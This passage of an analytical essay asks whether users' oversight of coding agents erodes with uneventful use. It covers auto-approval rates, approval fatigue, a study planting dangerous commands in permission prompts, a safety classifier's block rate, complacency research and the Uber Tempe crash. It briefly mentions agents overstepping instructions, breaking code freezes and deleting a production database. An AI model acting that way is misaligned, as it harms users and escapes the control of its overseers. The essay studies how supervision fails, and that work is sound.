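Auto-approval could rise without any user changing their habits if users who auto-approve are more likely to keep using the agent. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new users always auto-approve and the other 800 never do. If 8% of the auto-approvers and 3% of the others reach 750 sessions, 16 auto-approvers and 24 others remain, and the share of auto-approvers has risen from 20% to 40%.

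That is an extreme case, and some users' habits probably changed. But Anthropic's data show that the mix of users matters. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic suggests as one possible reason that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February.

Also, someone who loses a database in the thirtieth session may give up on agents and so never be counted among experienced users, though Jason Lemkin went back to Replit within days. If many people do leave, those who remain will have had better luck than average, and their confidence will rest partly on that luck.

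Claude Code required manual approval unless the user changed the setting, so even new users who disliked prompts started with them. Some of the rise in automatic approval may come from these users finding the setting they had wanted all along, a possibility Anthropic mentions. Their attitude to supervision would not have changed with use.

A later report by Anthropic doesn't separate people who change how they supervise the agent from people who stop using it. It covers a longer period, October 2025 to April 2026, but its sample of about 400,000 sessions comes from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions each.

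The February figures provide part of the base rate for the Bayesian comparison. Very experienced users run over 40% of their sessions on full auto-approve, so finding that setting after a heavy user's loss is weak evidence of drift.

### What a 97% approval rate means

People who keep approval prompts on may still not read them. Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and described "approval fatigue," in which they stop paying close attention. In August 2026 it put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users were clicking through by reflex.

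A high approval rate doesn't show that supervision has weakened. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of prompts, while someone who approves them all without reading them will approve 100%. To judge supervision, we need to know what share of the dangerous prompts people refuse, and we can infer almost nothing about that from the overall approval rate.

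The increase from 93% to 97% means that refusals fell from 7% to 3%. This could mean that oversight weakened or, equally, that the agent proposed fewer bad commands. Anthropic does not give the period or sample for either number, so the two groups of users may not be comparable.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to refuse when they are paying attention. But people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, and a plan usually comes at a natural pause in the work, whereas a permission prompt interrupts it.

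Settings files show that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Such rules can accumulate even if trust doesn't grow, because a user who adds one out of annoyance in the second week will still have it in the thirtieth.

### A dangerous command among harmless ones

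To test people's attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

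The testers also got worse as harmless prompts accumulated. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. No other evidence on coding agents discussed here comes as close to showing that oversight weakens through uneventful use.

The early refusal rate is in some ways more important than its decline. When the rate falls from 17% to 5%, the share of dangerous commands that get through rises from 83% to 95%, a relative increase of only about 14%. Fresh testers would have approved most of the dangerous commands that tired testers approve. If ordinary users behave like this, approval prompts are a poor safeguard from the first day, and the later decline makes them only slightly worse.

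The testers' refusal rate of 13.6% is more than four times the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users refuse in general, so many of the testers who refused had presumably noticed the danger. By the end of a long session, the testers' rate was 5%, close to the general rate. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ, but it suggests that late in a session people hardly distinguished a dangerous command from a routine one.

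Success may not have caused the decline. The testers may have been tired or bored, which would also happen with an agent they distrusted. Selection could also explain it, if the people who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Each session lasted hours at most, so the experiment cannot show how weeks of good results affect someone who starts each day rested.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer working on a live database might read more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Earlier, however, it had reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and had written that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

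### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Psychologists studied this kind of inattention before coding agents existed. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people worked on a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to notice.

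The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures.

The experiments compared steady reliability with changing reliability, whereas the drift account is about trouble-free use accumulating over time. People may stop checking a machine because it is predictable, and a machine can be predictable without having a clean record. Still, an agent that has worked well every day for a month is very steady, so the results may apply to it.

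The effect disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task. They then detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. A developer who only watches an agent may therefore stay alert. But people use agents in large part so that they can do something else meanwhile, and a developer who starts a job and turns to email is in the condition where the effect appeared.

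If attention can drop within twenty minutes, Lemkin's nine days were long enough for drift, at least in attention. But such a fast drop is also evidence against accounts in which trust builds up over months. If attention drops within the first half hour, a user is already at risk on the first afternoon, and the weeks before a loss in the second month may have added little. The experiment with the planted command supports this too, since the decline there happened within a session.

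These were laboratory tasks with no real losses. Parasuraman and colleagues measured whether people noticed failures, not whether they disabled safeguards. Switching off a sandbox is a decision, so explaining it requires different evidence.

### Near misses that feel like successes

Some evidence comes from research on near misses, events in which luck helped to prevent a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version of the scenario. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and differently after a failure.

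In a second set of studies, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not know of one. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling of risk comes from association and the estimate comes from applying rules, so one can change without the other.

This matters for anyone who tries to detect drift by asking users about it. A developer might give the same estimate in January and June of how likely an agent is to delete the wrong folder, yet be willing to give the agent far more access in June.

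*Management Insights* (2008), the journal's summary of the paper, applies the idea to debris strikes on earlier shuttle flights before the loss of Columbia, and argues that NASA should have counted those flights as near misses instead of successes.

Near misses are better evidence that people come to tolerate warning signs than that they relax after a quiet period. Suppose an agent tries to delete the wrong folder and fails only because another program has a file open. If the user thinks "no harm done" and carries on, the event has made the agent seem safer when it should have made it seem less safe. Lemkin's case was similar, in that the agent broke code freezes before the deletion.

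A near miss can lead to complacency or to action, depending on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined when each occurs, using decisions about a house in a hurricane's path, a Caribbean cruise and an oil rig facing a storm. According to the abstract quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015), people underestimate later danger when they see the event as a disaster that did not occur. A harness that reported "this command would have deleted 40,000 files" might encourage a more cautious interpretation, though these studies did not test this.

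Like most laboratory work on risk, these studies used hypothetical choices. They show that one piece of information can shift a decision, but not that months of small incidents lower a real user's standards. However, the participants included NASA staff, who might have been expected to judge such risks better.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

Evidence from real supervision over time is rare because few systems record what the supervisor was doing. One that did was a test car fitted with Uber's automated driving system, which killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on video from inside the car, the system's data and the operator's phone records.

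The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second loop of a fixed test route. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Once it determined that a collision was imminent, it was designed to leave the response to the operator.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or hit her less hard. Human oversight could have prevented or reduced the harm here, unlike in a deletion that takes a single command.

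She put the phone by the centre console at the start of the trip and glanced away for long periods throughout, so the video doesn't show her attention fading as the trip went on. If her attention had drifted, it had done so on earlier trips. The NTSB calls this kind of prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

The human-factors writer Marc Green also blames routine, but he objects to the term "complacency" because he thinks it wrongly places the fault in the operator's mind. In *Death By Uber 4*, he argues that the operator was bound to lose vigilance after the car had completed the route 72 times without incident. If he is right, telling users of AI agents to stay alert will not achieve much.

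Uber had also removed safeguards, which is easier to establish than a change in someone's attention. It had cut the operators in each car from two to one. According to the NTSB, a new tablet interface had made monitoring simpler, but the cut gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a backup. This fits the pattern of a relaxed safeguard, although a simpler interface is a different reason for relaxing it than a clean record. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving, without fully replacing them. That is closer to a safeguard that was missing by design.

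Uber had the means to review its operators' behaviour after each trip but rarely did so. Comparing an operator's first loops with the latest ones would have shown whether attention was declining. After the crash, the company put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

The log of an agent session is much less informative than a camera in a car. It can show that a user approved a command after two seconds, but not whether the user read it. To find out, a company could occasionally plant a harmless test prompt, as Anthropic did with its testers, and see whether its staff still refused it after six months.
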